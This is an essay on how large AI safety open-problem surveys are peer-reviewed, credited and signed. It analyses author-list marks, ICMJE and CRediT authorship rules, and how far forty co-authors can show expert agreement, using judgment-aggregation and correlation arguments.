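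The journal accepts a paper if the evidence supports its claims and some of the journal's readers would be interested. This works well for an experiment. But a survey's most important claims are that these are the right problems and that the categories are sensible, and it's not obvious what evidence would support or refute those claims. A reviewer can easily ask for a missing citation, a clearer definition or a more cautious sentence, but would find it much harder to show that the survey should have listed a nineteenth challenge or that two of the 18 don't belong.

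Three reviewers also can't cover a survey this wide. For an expert to check all 18 challenges in the language model survey, each reviewer would need to know six of them well, with no overlap. That is unlikely when the subjects range from reasoning in language models to labour markets. Some challenges probably had no expert reviewer at the journal, so the only experts who checked them were co-authors, advisors and people who commented on drafts. There were many of these people, but people the lead author chose are less likely than a journal's reviewers to tell him that the whole plan is wrong.

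The reviewers' independence also has limits. TMLR asks authors to submit without their names, but the surveys were already on arXiv with full author lists, so a reviewer of the language model survey or the governance survey could easily find out that Yoshua Bengio was an author. Knowing this may have made some reviewers more generous and others more demanding, but the published papers don't show whether it did.

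The RLHF survey, the language model survey (TMLR, 2024) and the governance survey (TMLR, 2025) all have a Survey Certification, which the journal reserves for exceptionally thorough or insightful papers, according to its *Accepted papers* page. The RLHF survey also has a Featured Certification, which goes to papers that a leading conference would probably choose for a talk. The language model survey also has an Expert Certification (TMLR, 2024), which only means that at least one author is among the journal's Expert Reviewers. It is therefore evidence about the author list and not about the text, and a paper with 42 authors is more likely to qualify than one with four.

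The survey mark is better evidence of quality than the expert mark. Reviewers recommend it, the editor nominates the paper, and at least one editor-in-chief has to approve it. Under TMLR's reviewer guidelines, certifications are the place for judgments about a paper's significance and likely impact, so acceptance alone isn't such a judgment. A reader who learns only that a survey "passed peer review at TMLR" knows that reviewers found its claims adequately supported, but not whether they thought its list of problems was a good one.

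Some useful criticism comes from outside the journal. Under the LessWrong post about the RLHF survey, a reader who had worked on RLHF listed several papers that the survey didn't cite, including some of the reader's own. The reader received thanks and a promise to consider adding each one. Comments like this are quick and come from people who know the literature, though people are best at noticing when their own work is missing. This one concerned only citations, the easiest part of a survey to correct after publication.

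### What did arXiv change in 2025?

Readers could comment on drafts like this because the authors posted them on arXiv before any journal had accepted them. In late October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would no longer normally take review articles or position papers unless a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review. It said moderators were receiving too many such papers, many of them easy to produce with AI tools and little more than annotated lists of references.

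That complaint doesn't describe open-problem surveys very well, since they consist largely of research questions. But the rule applies to types of paper, regardless of quality. Moderators could reasonably class an open-problem survey as a review article, because it summarises the literature, or as a position paper, because it argues about what researchers should do next.

The rule would have delayed all three surveys. The RLHF survey took about five months to go from arXiv to the journal (July to December 2023), the language model survey also took about five (April to September 2024), and the governance survey took nine (July 2024 to April 2025). In this field, a list of unsolved problems can be partly out of date after nine months. But any errors the reviewers caught would not have circulated for months under thirty or forty names.

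The rule doesn't stop people from writing these papers. In 2026 Casper and a different group of co-authors published *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* in TMLR, which lists 16 safety challenges for models whose parameters anyone can download. Lead authors can also post a draft on their own website or a forum while the journal considers it. This is easier for a well-known nonprofit or company, whose site people already read, than for a doctoral student. So the rule may give organisations with their own audience a small advantage in deciding which lists of problems people see first.

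## How is credit given, and who answers for the whole paper?

People use a survey's author list to give credit for the work and to find somebody who will answer for its mistakes. Both are hard with forty names, so lead authors have tried a few ways to help, starting with small marks beside the names.

### What can readers learn from the title pages?

Anwar and colleagues use the most detailed marks. Anwar comes first, unmarked and on his own line, and readers in machine learning will take him to be the lead. The next 14 people have an asterisk, for "major contribution". In the next block of 16, 11 people have no mark and five have a double dagger, for "advisory role". Ten more advisors follow, and David Krueger, also an advisor, comes last.

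A reader can conclude little more than that Anwar and the 14 people after him did most of the work. The 11 people without a mark might each have written a page, rewritten a paragraph or found references. An advisor might have read all 100 pages or talked to Anwar once. Krueger probably supervised the project and Lilian Edwards, the law professor, probably advised mostly on legal questions, but both have the same double dagger.

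The order of the names doesn't help much either. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an advisor, is listed 23rd, just ahead of Gabriel Recchia, who has no mark. If the order reflects the amount of work, at least one advisor did more than a co-author who may have drafted text. Otherwise, readers can learn nothing from the order inside that block.

The governance survey marks only its two leads, Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall. According to a note, they contributed equally, are both corresponding authors, and randomised their order. The page doesn't describe what the other 31 did, so a doctoral student who drafted a whole section would look the same as a professor who commented on one paragraph. Stephen Casper comes third, and since the list isn't alphabetical, a reader may guess that he did the most after the leads, but nothing on the page confirms it.

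Anwar and colleagues sort their co-authors roughly by role but don't say who vouches for the whole text. Reuel and colleagues identify the two people who vouch for theirs but don't sort the other co-authors. Neither paper shows who wrote each section, which would take a list like the appendix to the 2025 report on multi-agent risks.

### What happens to the marks in a citation database?

Citations leave out these marks. Reuel and Bucknall ask readers to cite their paper as "Reuel, Bucknall, et al.", which keeps both names visible. But many reference styles shorten a long list to its first author, so a random draw decided whose name most people will see. In particle physics, the first name is decided by alphabetical order. According to the American Institute of Physics, the paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson is known as "G. Aad, et al." because Georges Aad, then a fairly junior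 physicist, was listed first.

Citation databases treat everyone on the author list alike. The usual measure of a researcher's record is the h-index, the largest number h such that the person has h papers with at least h citations each. *Measuring co-authorship and networking-adjusted scientific impact* (2008) objects that such measures count every paper and citation in full for each author, whatever that author contributed. *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024) makes the same complaint about the h-index and field-weighted citation impact, which compares a paper's citations with the average for similar papers.

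Suppose other papers cite a survey with 42 authors 500 times. A database adds 500 citations to each author's record, or 21,000 in total. If it divided them equally, each author would get about 12. That would be unfair to Anwar, who did far more than a forty-second of the work, but the current method gives an advisor who read one section as much credit as him.

Databases can even disagree about who wrote a paper. The archive that holds the preprint lists the philosopher Habgood-Coote (2019) as the only author of *What's the Point of Authors?*, an article about who should count as an author. A Boise State University database lists 41 authors for the same article, starting with Andersen and Bailey and ending with Habgood-Coote, and gives no explanation. A hiring committee that searched this database for any of the other 40 people would credit them with the article.

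### Would an advisor count as an author in medicine?

Medicine has the best-known rules about this. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, written by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, an author has to meet all four of these criteria:

- making a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to getting, analysing or interpreting its data;
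- drafting the text or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
- approving the final version;
- agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that somebody investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

The committee wrote these rules for medical journals, so breaking them in a machine learning paper is not in itself misconduct. They are still a useful test because they spell out what most people vaguely expect of an author. The table applies them to the three kinds of co-author in an open-problem survey, treating the literature the survey covers as its "data".

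| Criterion | Lead author | Section author | Advisor who commented on one section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial contribution | Yes | Yes, to one part | Only if the advice changed the survey's plan or content |
| Drafting or critical review | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the comments were about substance |
| Final approval | Yes | Yes, if the lead sent round the final version | The same |
| Accountability for all aspects | Yes | Depends on how strictly one reads it | Doubtful |

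Whether a section author qualifies for authorship depends on how strictly one reads the accountability criterion. On a lenient reading, the section author only has to pass a complaint on to the right colleague and make sure that somebody deals with it. Anyone who knows who wrote what can do that, and ICMJE expects each author to be able to identify which co-authors are responsible for other parts. But ICMJE is stricter about large groups, whose members should take public responsibility for the work and have "full confidence" in what the other authors did. An economist who joined the language model survey to write about jobs could hardly have full confidence in its pages on finding circuits inside neural networks, except by trusting the people who wrote them.

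Whether someone in an "advisory role" qualifies as an author depends on what they contributed. ICMJE suggests the wording "served as scientific advisors" for acknowledging people whose contributions don't justify authorship. Someone who helped to choose the 18 challenges and then argued over the draft would meet the first two criteria, even if listed as an advisor. Someone who only sent a page of comments on one section would probably fail the first, and should then be acknowledged with the 29 people whom Anwar and colleagues thank by name.

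ICMJE doesn't allow chatbots to be authors, because they can't be responsible for the accuracy and originality of the work. A chatbot that drafted several pages of a survey would still fail this accountability criterion. An advisor who would answer a complaint about the survey with "I only advised" is in a similar position, although the advisor could have chosen to take responsibility.

Some editors and researchers think the rules are too demanding. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* calls the ICMJE criteria "not always practical" as more disciplines contribute to the same work. Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, argue that it may be unrealistic to expect every author of a multidisciplinary paper to take responsibility for all of it. They would hold each author accountable for their own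 contribution and require at least one person to take responsibility for the whole. They also want a clear description of what everyone did.

This is the fairest standard for the surveys, and a section author clearly qualifies under it. The governance survey meets the requirement that someone answer for the whole paper, because its two leads do, but it doesn't describe what the other 31 authors contributed. The language model survey roughly describes contributions but doesn't say who is responsible for the whole paper, though hardly anyone would doubt that it is Anwar. Each survey could have met the standard with one more paragraph.

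ICMJE recommends that a large group decide who will be an author before the work starts. Leads and co-authors may never have discussed this, and their universities often don't ask them to. Kiermer and colleagues report a search of authorship guidelines at 145 leading American research universities. Only 59 (41 per cent) told prospective authors to meet and discuss their expectations. Nobody outside the projects knows whether Anwar offered people a major contribution at the beginning or assigned the asterisks at the end.

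### Would a standard list of roles help?

Many journals ask for contributions to be listed using the Contributor Role Taxonomy, or CRediT. *CRediT role descriptors*, from the US National Information Standards Organization (NISO), defines 14 roles, including conceptualization, methodology, software, supervision, "writing – original draft" and "writing – review & editing". CRediT became an American national standard in 2022. Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, notes that each role can also be marked as lead, equal or supporting.

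CRediT suits experiments better than surveys. A survey involves little software and few results to validate, so most co-authors would have one or both of the writing roles. The governance survey would still benefit from CRediT, since readers could see who drafted and who reviewed. But they couldn't tell who drafted which section, because CRediT doesn't record sections. Putting authors' names on each section, as the Stanford team did in 2021, tells readers more than CRediT's 14 roles do.

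CRediT also doesn't decide who is an author, and NISO says it isn't meant to. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) complains that trivial work, such as making a critical comment or preparing a presentation, can earn a role. It proposes allocating credit in a way that separates those who contributed more from those who contributed less, for example by ranking the authors. A lead could do this for a survey, but would have to tell 41 colleagues where each of them ranked. That may be why the two leads of the governance survey drew lots and nobody openly ranked the rest.

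### How unusual are forty authors?

In *Hyperauthorship*, Cronin (2001) named the practice of listing so many authors that the list no longer shows who did the work. He was mainly concerned with biomedical research, where some papers listed honorary authors and trust in published work was declining. He discussed what he called the radical model, which would replace authors with lists of contributors and a record of exactly what each contributed. In *Who dunnit?*, Davenport and Cronin (2001) described hyperauthorship as involving "scores or even hundreds" of authors and proposed a notation for tracking each person's contributions across papers.

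Whether the surveys count depends on the cut-off. A survey with 42 authors has more than two score, so it fits the 2001 description. Some later researchers use a cut-off of 100 authors, which only the 2021 Stanford report on foundation models would meet. All the surveys have far fewer authors than the papers of large physics collaborations. In the sample used by *How many authors does it really need to write a paper?*, an article on the blog Elephant in the Lab, papers in physics and astronomy had a mean of 1,268 authors and a maximum of 5,154. The sample covers only the 20 highest-performing authors in each subject, so a typical physics paper has far fewer. Unlocking Research (2016), a Cambridge University blog, describes a 33-page physics article with nine pages of text and 24 pages of names.

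In the largest of those collaborations, physicists sign alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed most, and they need other ways to find out who did what. *When Authorship Isn't Enough*, a study based on interviews with physicists, covers both formal and informal ways of giving credit. AI safety researchers probably also get credit informally, because the field is small enough that an employer can ask Anwar what a co-author did. That helps co-authors who apply for jobs in the field, but not a philosopher or an economist whose university has never heard of him.

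Computer science has been moving in the same direction from a much lower base. Here are the most useful recent figures:

| Group of papers | Authors per paper | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, 1930 to 1970 | about 2, hardly changing | *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) |
| AI preprints by academics, 2021 | 3.97 | *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) |
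| AI preprints by academics, 2025 | about 5 | the same |
| Machine learning preprints, 2021 to 2025 | about 5.0 | the same |
| Computational linguistics preprints, 2021 to 2025 | about 6.0 | the same |

The mean number of authors per accepted paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). It attributes the rise partly to real collaboration between sites and partly to looser ideas of who counts as a contributor. Times Higher Education's *Is co-authorship of academic papers out of control?* reports that co-authorship also grew by 40 per cent or more in 20 of 56 social science categories between 1980 and 2013.

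So the general trend explains little about the surveys. The four from 2023 to 2025 have between 29 and 42 authors, about six to eight times the average for a machine learning preprint. They are closer to the exceptions in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). One of those, a summary of a computer vision competition, has 100 authors because such papers usually list every team's members. Another has 77 because building a multilingual benchmark took a lot of engineering. A survey's authors each contribute a piece of knowledge, which is much harder to measure than entering a competition or cleaning data.

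Language models may soon change the number of authors too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites research finding that the long decline of solo authorship stopped or reversed around 2022 in 23 of 26 fields. The change was strongest in fields where models can do the writing, coding and statistics. If a lead author can now write a first draft of a survey alone but still recruits forty people, the more likely reason is that they want those people's judgment or names rather than help with the writing.

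### Can anyone answer for the whole paper?

The philosophers Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla argue that nobody can answer for the whole paper in some large collaborations, which they call radically collaborative research. Specialists divide the work so finely that none of them has the expertise to check all the other parts. Each specialist also has to make judgment calls, such as how strong the evidence must be before they treat a result as settled. Those calls depend partly on their interests, which may conflict with their collaborators', and on which mistakes they most want to avoid. The finished paper combines these judgments without recording them, so if it turns out to be wrong, nobody can explain the basis for the whole paper.

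Their remedy is a social model of the collaboration. Physicists already describe how their apparatus turns events into data, so others can see where errors might get in. A social model would describe how the group turned many people's work into one claim, and which interests and values affected that claim. A contribution statement is a small first step towards such a model, though it leaves out those interests.

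Not everyone is as worried. Bertolotti (2017), in *Science-Like Gossip, or Gossip-Like Science?*, gives a critical account of the argument for alarm, in which the loss of accountability is one of the chief reasons. A group might also be able to answer for a paper even if no single member can. Palermos (2022), in *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations*, reports that several philosophers, including Huebner, deny that a collective can itself be responsible, and he explores the case that it can. A survey's co-authors are a poor example of such a collective. A physics collaboration keeps an office, committees and procedures for years after a paper appears, while 42 survey authors go back to their own projects, so in practice complaints can only go to the lead author's email address.

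Reuel and Bucknall stand behind all of the governance survey, so they presumably read every page. If a reader tells them that the section on tamper-proof hardware misdescribes a result, they can look up the cited paper, ask the co-author who knows about chips, and post a corrected version, and neither of them has to be a hardware engineer. The evidence in an experiment may depend on how somebody calibrated a detector one night, but most of a survey's evidence is in published papers that anyone can check. Two leads who read everything can therefore answer for the facts in the whole paper, and the philosophers' argument applies less strongly there.

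Section authors may judge problems by different standards. One may call a problem open if no method works on the largest models, and another may call it open if the existing method costs too much. A third may leave out a problem because they think a rival group has exaggerated it. The leads would read three sensible lists and have no way to notice the difference in standards. They would have to ask each author and put the answers in the paper for readers to benefit. Casper and colleagues came closest to this with their appendix of reasons for calling each problem tractable or fundamental.

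Leads can also limit what they have to answer for. Reuel and colleagues make no claims about whether solutions to their problems are feasible, and they call their list an "incomplete catalog", so a missing problem wouldn't prove them wrong. Anwar and colleagues describe their survey as the most comprehensive and detailed treatment to date. Someone has to be able to defend that claim, and a person who wrote one challenge can't, because it depends on all 18 challenges and on every earlier survey.

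### Why do people join, and why do leads want them?

Junior researchers benefit a lot from this arrangement. A student who writes about seven pages gets full credit for the citations to a widely read paper and is listed as an author alongside Yoshua Bengio. Citations matter because, as Bertolotti puts it, citation indexes rule the academic job market. The student also gets to know dozens of people who may later hire them or review their work. The risk is low, since a mistake on someone else's page does little harm to a person far down the author list.

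The lead author gets specialist knowledge from co-authors, and reach and legitimacy from the well-known ones. Co-authors may also bring citations, partly by citing the paper themselves. *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* suggests that some primary authors share authorship for this reason. If each of 42 authors cited a survey in two later papers, it could collect up to 84 citations without anyone else citing it.

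The evidence on citations gives less support to very long author lists. *Team size matters* (Larivière, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2014) studied articles from 1900 to 2011 and found that papers with more authors had more impact, and not only because of self-citation, but that the returns diminished as teams grew. *Characterizing the highly cited articles* (2018) looked at the top one per cent of papers by citations and found a benefit up to about 10 authors and no clear effect above that. These are correlations, and good projects may attract more people. They also cover research of all kinds, not surveys in particular. Still, a lead who only wanted citations would have little reason to go from ten authors to forty, so knowledge, reach and legitimacy are better explanations for the longer lists.

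Critics object that this kind of credit is too easy to get. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* describes the worry about gift authorship, where a paper lists senior colleagues who contributed too little, or where researchers share authorship with juniors to help their careers. Both could happen in a survey. Because databases don't divide citations among authors, adding a fortieth author gives that person a paper and takes nothing from the lead or the other 38, so nobody involved has a reason to refuse.

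There is no evidence that any of the surveys contain gift authors. Anwar and colleagues printed "advisory role" beside 16 names, which is more open than a lead handing out honorary authorship would be. The harm comes later, when a database drops the double daggers that mark these roles and a hiring committee sees only a heavily cited paper.

### Would it be fairer to leave the advisors out?

Moving advisors and reviewers to the acknowledgements would shorten the author lists but hide real work. Without writing any of the text, an advisor who persuades a lead to drop a false claim, or to merge two challenges that are really one, may improve the survey more than someone who drafts four pages. ICMJE warns against using its criteria to shut people out. Anyone who has made a substantial contribution should be able to review the draft and approve the final version, so that they can qualify as authors.

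The history of science gives reason for caution here. *Against Authorship*, Habgood-Coote's essay for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes the "invisible technicians" of early modern science. Their employers didn't name them as authors, partly because technicians lacked a gentleman's social standing, which readers associated with credibility. *The credit line* makes a similar point about laboratory assistants, usually women, who got no credit for essential work.

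Habgood-Coote argues that authorship has several functions that can conflict, including allocating credit, helping readers judge credibility and making somebody accountable. In an open-problem survey, different people often fulfil these functions. The section authors have earned most of the credit for the text, a famous advisor adds the most credibility, and the leads are the ones who can answer for it. The surveys put them all on one list, so readers can easily assume that a famous person on it wrote or checked the pages.

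Shorter author lists would also remove useful information. Kiermer and colleagues condemn ghost authorship, in which a paper leaves out someone who contributed, because readers then can't hold that person accountable or learn about their conflicts of interest. If an advisor persuaded a lead to add the advisor's own research topic to a survey, the survey should name the advisor. An acknowledgement would be enough if it described what the advisor did.

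A compromise close to Cronin's radical model would list everyone with a description of their work and avoid arguments about who is an author, but people named only as contributors would lose the credit that comes with authorship. Hiring and promotion committees have no reliable way to count contributors, as Kiermer and colleagues point out. A lead who adopted this system alone would take citations away from their own collaborators and would probably find it harder to recruit another forty collaborators.

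## Does a long author list show that experts agree?

Readers also use author lists to judge how many experts share a paper's views, but a group can produce a joint text without agreeing. A list of problems signed by forty researchers from two dozen institutions therefore doesn't show that the field agrees about those problems. In a consensus, every member accepts the same claims, while aggregation combines members' separate contributions or judgments whether or not they agree. An open-problem survey is mostly aggregation, and some lead authors make this clear on the first page.

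### What do the authors say they agree on?

In a first-page note to their governance survey, Reuel and colleagues say that only the two lead authors necessarily endorse everything in it, so readers can count on only two of the 33 authors to support any particular claim. Most of the other 31 probably agree with most of the survey, but readers can't tell who doubts which claims.

The leads also limited how much a co-author had to agree with. They avoid taking a position on whether the governance proposals that motivate their problems are desirable or would work, and they admit that some of the aims conflict. Giving outsiders broad access to an AI system, for example, may make it harder to keep the system secure. They also warn that governments or companies could use tools for monitoring advanced chips to spy on legitimate users. A co-author who opposes monitoring chips could therefore still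 sign the survey, because it only lists the technical problems that somebody would have to solve first. The broadest claim Reuel and colleagues commit to is that progress on their problems can make AI governance more robust on balance.

"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", which has 29 authors, goes further. It states that its perspectives don't necessarily reflect the views of any individual author, even those who led it, or of their institutions. Taken literally, this means the review could contain a claim that none of the 29 believes. That is unlikely for most pages, but a sentence written as a compromise between two camps may not satisfy either of them.

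*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has a similar note. The paper proposes that independent auditors check leading AI companies' claims about safety and security, using information the companies don't publish, so it isn't an open-problem survey. Each of its 48 authors did significant writing, research or review for at least one section. Only Miles Brundage, the corresponding author, endorses every claim, and being an author doesn't commit anyone's employer. Seven of the 48, including Reuel and Bucknall, also wrote the governance survey, which may explain why the two notes have nearly the same wording.

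The note matters more in the auditing paper because that paper recommends a policy. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that an audit can give and propose the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. A newspaper that reported "48 experts call for level-two audits" would claim more than the authors do. It could safely report that Brundage calls for them and that 47 other people helped with the paper.

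Anwar and colleagues have no such note on their title page, but they say in the text that academics disagree about AI risks and how to reduce them. They argue that universities could help balance the influence of large companies over AI policy, but that this lack of consensus leaves researchers "unable to speak with one voice". Elsewhere they link the disagreement about how serious the risks are to gaps in the science, such as a poor understanding of how language models reason and safety tests that are unreliable outside narrow conditions.

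Anwar and colleagues leave open the question of a temporary pause in AI development, as they do with in-context learning. Supporters hope researchers could use a pause to develop safety protocols, while critics object that it might harm safety research or be impossible to enforce. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether governing bodies should try to moderate the pace of progress at all.

These papers are too few to show how common disclaimers are. A paper without a disclaimer may still have authors who disagree, since whoever led it may not have thought to include one.

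### How many authors have to want a problem on the list?

How much agreement a long list of problems shows depends on how the problems were chosen. One simple rule is to include a problem if any author wants it. Suppose a survey with 40 authors uses this rule, and each author independently has a 5 per cent chance of wanting some niche problem. The chance that none of them wants it is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. So the survey has an 87 per cent chance of including the problem, although 19 out of 20 experts wouldn't have chosen it.

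The opposite rule lets any author remove a problem. If each of the 40 authors independently has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a problem, the chance that none objects is again about 13 per cent. The survey would therefore usually omit a problem that 95 per cent of experts would accept.

Small changes to the number of supporters a problem needs make a large difference. The table shows the effect with the same 40 authors and 5 per cent chance of support.

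| Supporters needed | Chance that the problem gets in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 21 (a majority) | practically zero |

The number of authors matters too. If one supporter is enough to include a problem, the same problem would get into a survey by four people only 19 per cent of the time. A field's lists of problems could therefore grow because larger teams were writing its surveys, even if no expert had changed their mind about which problems are worth listing.

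If the 40 authors start with 100 candidate problems of this kind and each author wants five on average, each problem has an average of two supporters. If one supporter is enough to include a problem, the finished survey lists about 87. A reader who sees 40 names at the top might suppose that all 40 experts picked all 87.

Real practice is probably somewhere between the two rules. In *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers*, Bright, Dang and Heesen (2017) describe how they think co-authors usually work, based on their own experience and one study of research groups. Co-authors write the sections closest to their expertise and circulate drafts, and the others can veto statements they aren't willing to make, perhaps by rewording them. A problem can then get into a survey with only one supporter, but everyone has a chance to object.

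The veto is probably weak in the large surveys. If 40 authors could each independently veto a problem, each would have to be more than 98 per cent likely to accept it for the problem to have an even chance of being included. Few claims about AI safety are that uncontroversial, and a survey with more than 200 research questions would be very hard to write under such a rule. Most co-authors presumably don't object to a question in someone else's section just because they wouldn't have chosen it.

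These calculations assume that the authors decide independently. If all 40 always agreed, the niche problem would get in only 5 per cent of the time when it needed one supporter, and a problem with a 5 per cent chance of opposition would survive the veto 95 per cent of the time. Lead authors often recruit people they already know, so the true figures are probably less extreme than 87 and 13 per cent. The list of problems would then be closer to what each author wants, but partly because the authors' opinions varied less to begin with.

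### What if the authors voted on every claim?

A majority vote can produce a paper that contradicts itself, even though it seems a fair compromise between the two rules and would stop one enthusiast from adding a problem that nobody else cares about. Suppose three authors vote on three claims about the tests that developers use to find out what a model can do.

| | Current tests often miss dangerous abilities | If they do, better tests are the most urgent problem | Better tests are the most urgent problem |
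|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author B | Yes | No | No |
| Author C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three authors are being reasonable. Author A thinks the tests are poor and should therefore come first. Author B agrees that the tests are poor but thinks something else is more urgent. Author C thinks the tests are good enough, but would put them first if they weren't. So a majority thinks the tests are poor, and a majority thinks poor tests should come first, but a majority also thinks the tests should not come first. A paper that printed all three majority views would be inconsistent, even though no author is.

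Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is general. No rule for combining a group's judgments can work whatever the members think, count them all equally, apply the same standard to every claim, and give a verdict on every claim without contradictions.

Bright and colleagues ask which of these requirements co-authors could drop, starting from standards that scientists already accept. Researchers are supposed to judge a claim by the evidence and not by who makes it, so every co-author should count equally. They are supposed to question all claims, so every claim should need the same support. A paper's claims should be consistent, and its co-authors should accept whatever follows from them. But no scientific standard requires a group to publish a paper even when its members can't agree. So Bright and colleagues recommend majority voting on each claim, and no paper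 if the majority views are inconsistent. Under that rule, authors A, B and C would have to keep discussing their claims or give up on the paper.

They expect co-authors to keep discussing papers as they do now, without formal votes. The test is whether a majority of the co-authors support each claim in the finished text. Their own article has three authors, and they confirm in a note that at least two of them support everything in it.

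One alternative is to let experts decide questions about their own subjects. The Nobel laureate physicist Carlo Rubbia once told his team he couldn't ignore that people who worked on a part of the experiment had more weight on it than people who didn't. Open-problem surveys come close to this when section authors decide what goes into their sections, but this can lead to contradictions. Suppose everyone agrees with the middle claim in the table, that better tests are the most urgent problem if current tests are poor. The testing section's author writes that they are poor. The priorities section's author, who thinks they are good enough, writes that something else is most urgent. Each author's views are consistent, but the survey now includes both the middle claim and the claim that tests are poor, while denying the conclusion that follows from them. Self-contained sections make such a contradiction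 harder to spot, since few people read both.

A paper could instead require a larger majority and take no position on claims where neither side reaches it. In the three-claim example, a threshold above two-thirds would prevent outright contradictions. But in a group of 40, 27 authors could accept one premise and 27 the other, while as few as 14 accepted both. The paper would then state both premises and leave out the conclusion. Only unanimity always avoids this, but Bright and colleagues reject it as unrealistic for large groups, as the calculation about vetoes suggests.

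Bright and colleagues conclude that a scientist may sign a paper containing statements the scientist rejects, provided that most of the co-authors accept them. A majority would be 22 of the 42 authors for the language model survey and 17 of the 33 for the governance survey, so the endorsement of the governance survey's two leads falls far short. Every claim in that survey may still have majority support, but nobody has published a count. Bright and colleagues suggest that a group could circulate a list of the paper's central claims, ask for votes and edit the text to fit. Most leads could do this in a week or two with an online form.

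There is little evidence on how often real papers would pass this test. In *Judgment Aggregation in Science*, an earlier draft of the same argument, Bright, Dang and Heesen (2014) wrote that the little evidence available suggested that scientists don't follow the most plausible recommendations. In the 2017 version, they still call for research on how co-authors decide.

Equal votes also raise a difficulty for surveys that cover many disciplines. Under the majority rule, a law professor's vote on circuits inside neural networks would count as much as a specialist's. Bright and colleagues reply that a real expert should be able to explain why others should agree, and that the others may also simply defer, so the expert's view wins the vote. This is a sensible way to write a paper, but a majority of 22 could then reflect the judgment of one specialist and the trust of 21 others.

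Voting wouldn't remove the differences in standards between section authors either. The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects that a poll ignores the value judgments behind people's answers. Two section authors might both vote that a safety method "works" when one is thinking of a chatbot and the other of a system that controls a power station. Bright and colleagues would have the group discuss the risks openly and vote on them too. They add that a single author also leaves many value judgments unstated. That is true, but a single author at least applies the same ones throughout.

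### How many independent opinions do forty names represent?

Forty people who trust the same specialist provide less evidence than forty who each looked into the question. Suppose 40 authors each estimate the probability that researchers will solve a problem within five years, and a reader averages the estimates. If the authors' errors are independent, many cancel out, and the average is far more reliable than a single estimate. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the authors make.

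Let r be the correlation between any two authors' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If each estimate has variance σ², the average of n estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting these equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which is the number of independent opinions that the n authors are worth. For 40 authors and r = 0.2, that is 40 ÷ 8.8, or about 4.5. The value 0.2 is only an illustration, not a measurement of how closely survey authors agree, so the table shows several others.

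| Correlation r | 10 authors are worth | 40 authors are worth | Upper limit for any number of authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the average correlation between authors' opinions (r) is 0.2, going from ten authors to 40 adds about one independent opinion. Even a thousand authors would be equivalent to fewer than five independent opinions. So once a survey has ten or fifteen authors, the number of authors matters much less than how differently they think.

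A reader who wants many independent opinions should therefore look for a varied author list. Suppose 20 authors come from one research community and 20 from another, with a correlation of 0.2 inside each community and none between them. Each group counts as about 4.2 independent opinions, and the two together count as 8.3, nearly twice as many as 40 people from a single community. This is a good reason to include economists, lawyers and critics in a survey, as Anwar and colleagues tried to do, as long as they gave opinions on the same questions. An economist who commented only on the pages about jobs adds no evidence for the pages on jailbreaks.

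The correlation is probably well above zero, because survey authors read much of the same literature and some have written earlier surveys together. They also comment on one shared draft, so they see what their colleagues think before forming a view, whereas some formal consensus procedures collect everyone's judgment first. The philosopher Miriam Solomon warns that deliberating groups are prone to groupthink, in which peer pressure leads members to suppress evidence that doesn't fit. She would rather pool people's judgments without discussion. Another philosopher, K. Brad Wray, thinks that co-authors need to deliberate and can guard against groupthink. Bright and colleagues agree that discussion is needed, but not that it has to end in consensus.

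Discussion can also make opinions more accurate. Two people who disagree may reach the same opinion because one of them showed the other a paper they had missed. The formula can't distinguish this from two people giving in to a famous colleague, and readers of the finished survey can't either.

The formula also assumes that all n authors formed an opinion on the question. For a claim deep inside one section of a survey, perhaps three did. If their opinions have a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to about two independent opinions, regardless of how many authors the survey lists.

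### Does an author have to believe the paper?

Two of the three philosophers who recommended majority voting later went further and argued that a researcher may properly publish a conclusion that is false, that the total evidence doesn't support and that the researcher doesn't believe (Dang and Bright 2021, *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*). Some philosophers say that a proper assertion must be true or known, others that the speaker must have good reasons for it, and others that the speaker must believe it. Dang and Bright think that none of these rules applies to the main conclusions of scientific papers.

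Dang and Bright imagine a scientist called Zahra, who follows the best practices of her field and arrives at a surprising hypothesis. She knows that existing research, on the whole, goes against it, but she publishes it anyway and argues for it in talks. The reviewers are sceptical but think the work is well done, and later research proves her wrong. Dang and Bright hold that Zahra did what a scientist should do, because others needed to hear about her hypothesis to test it.

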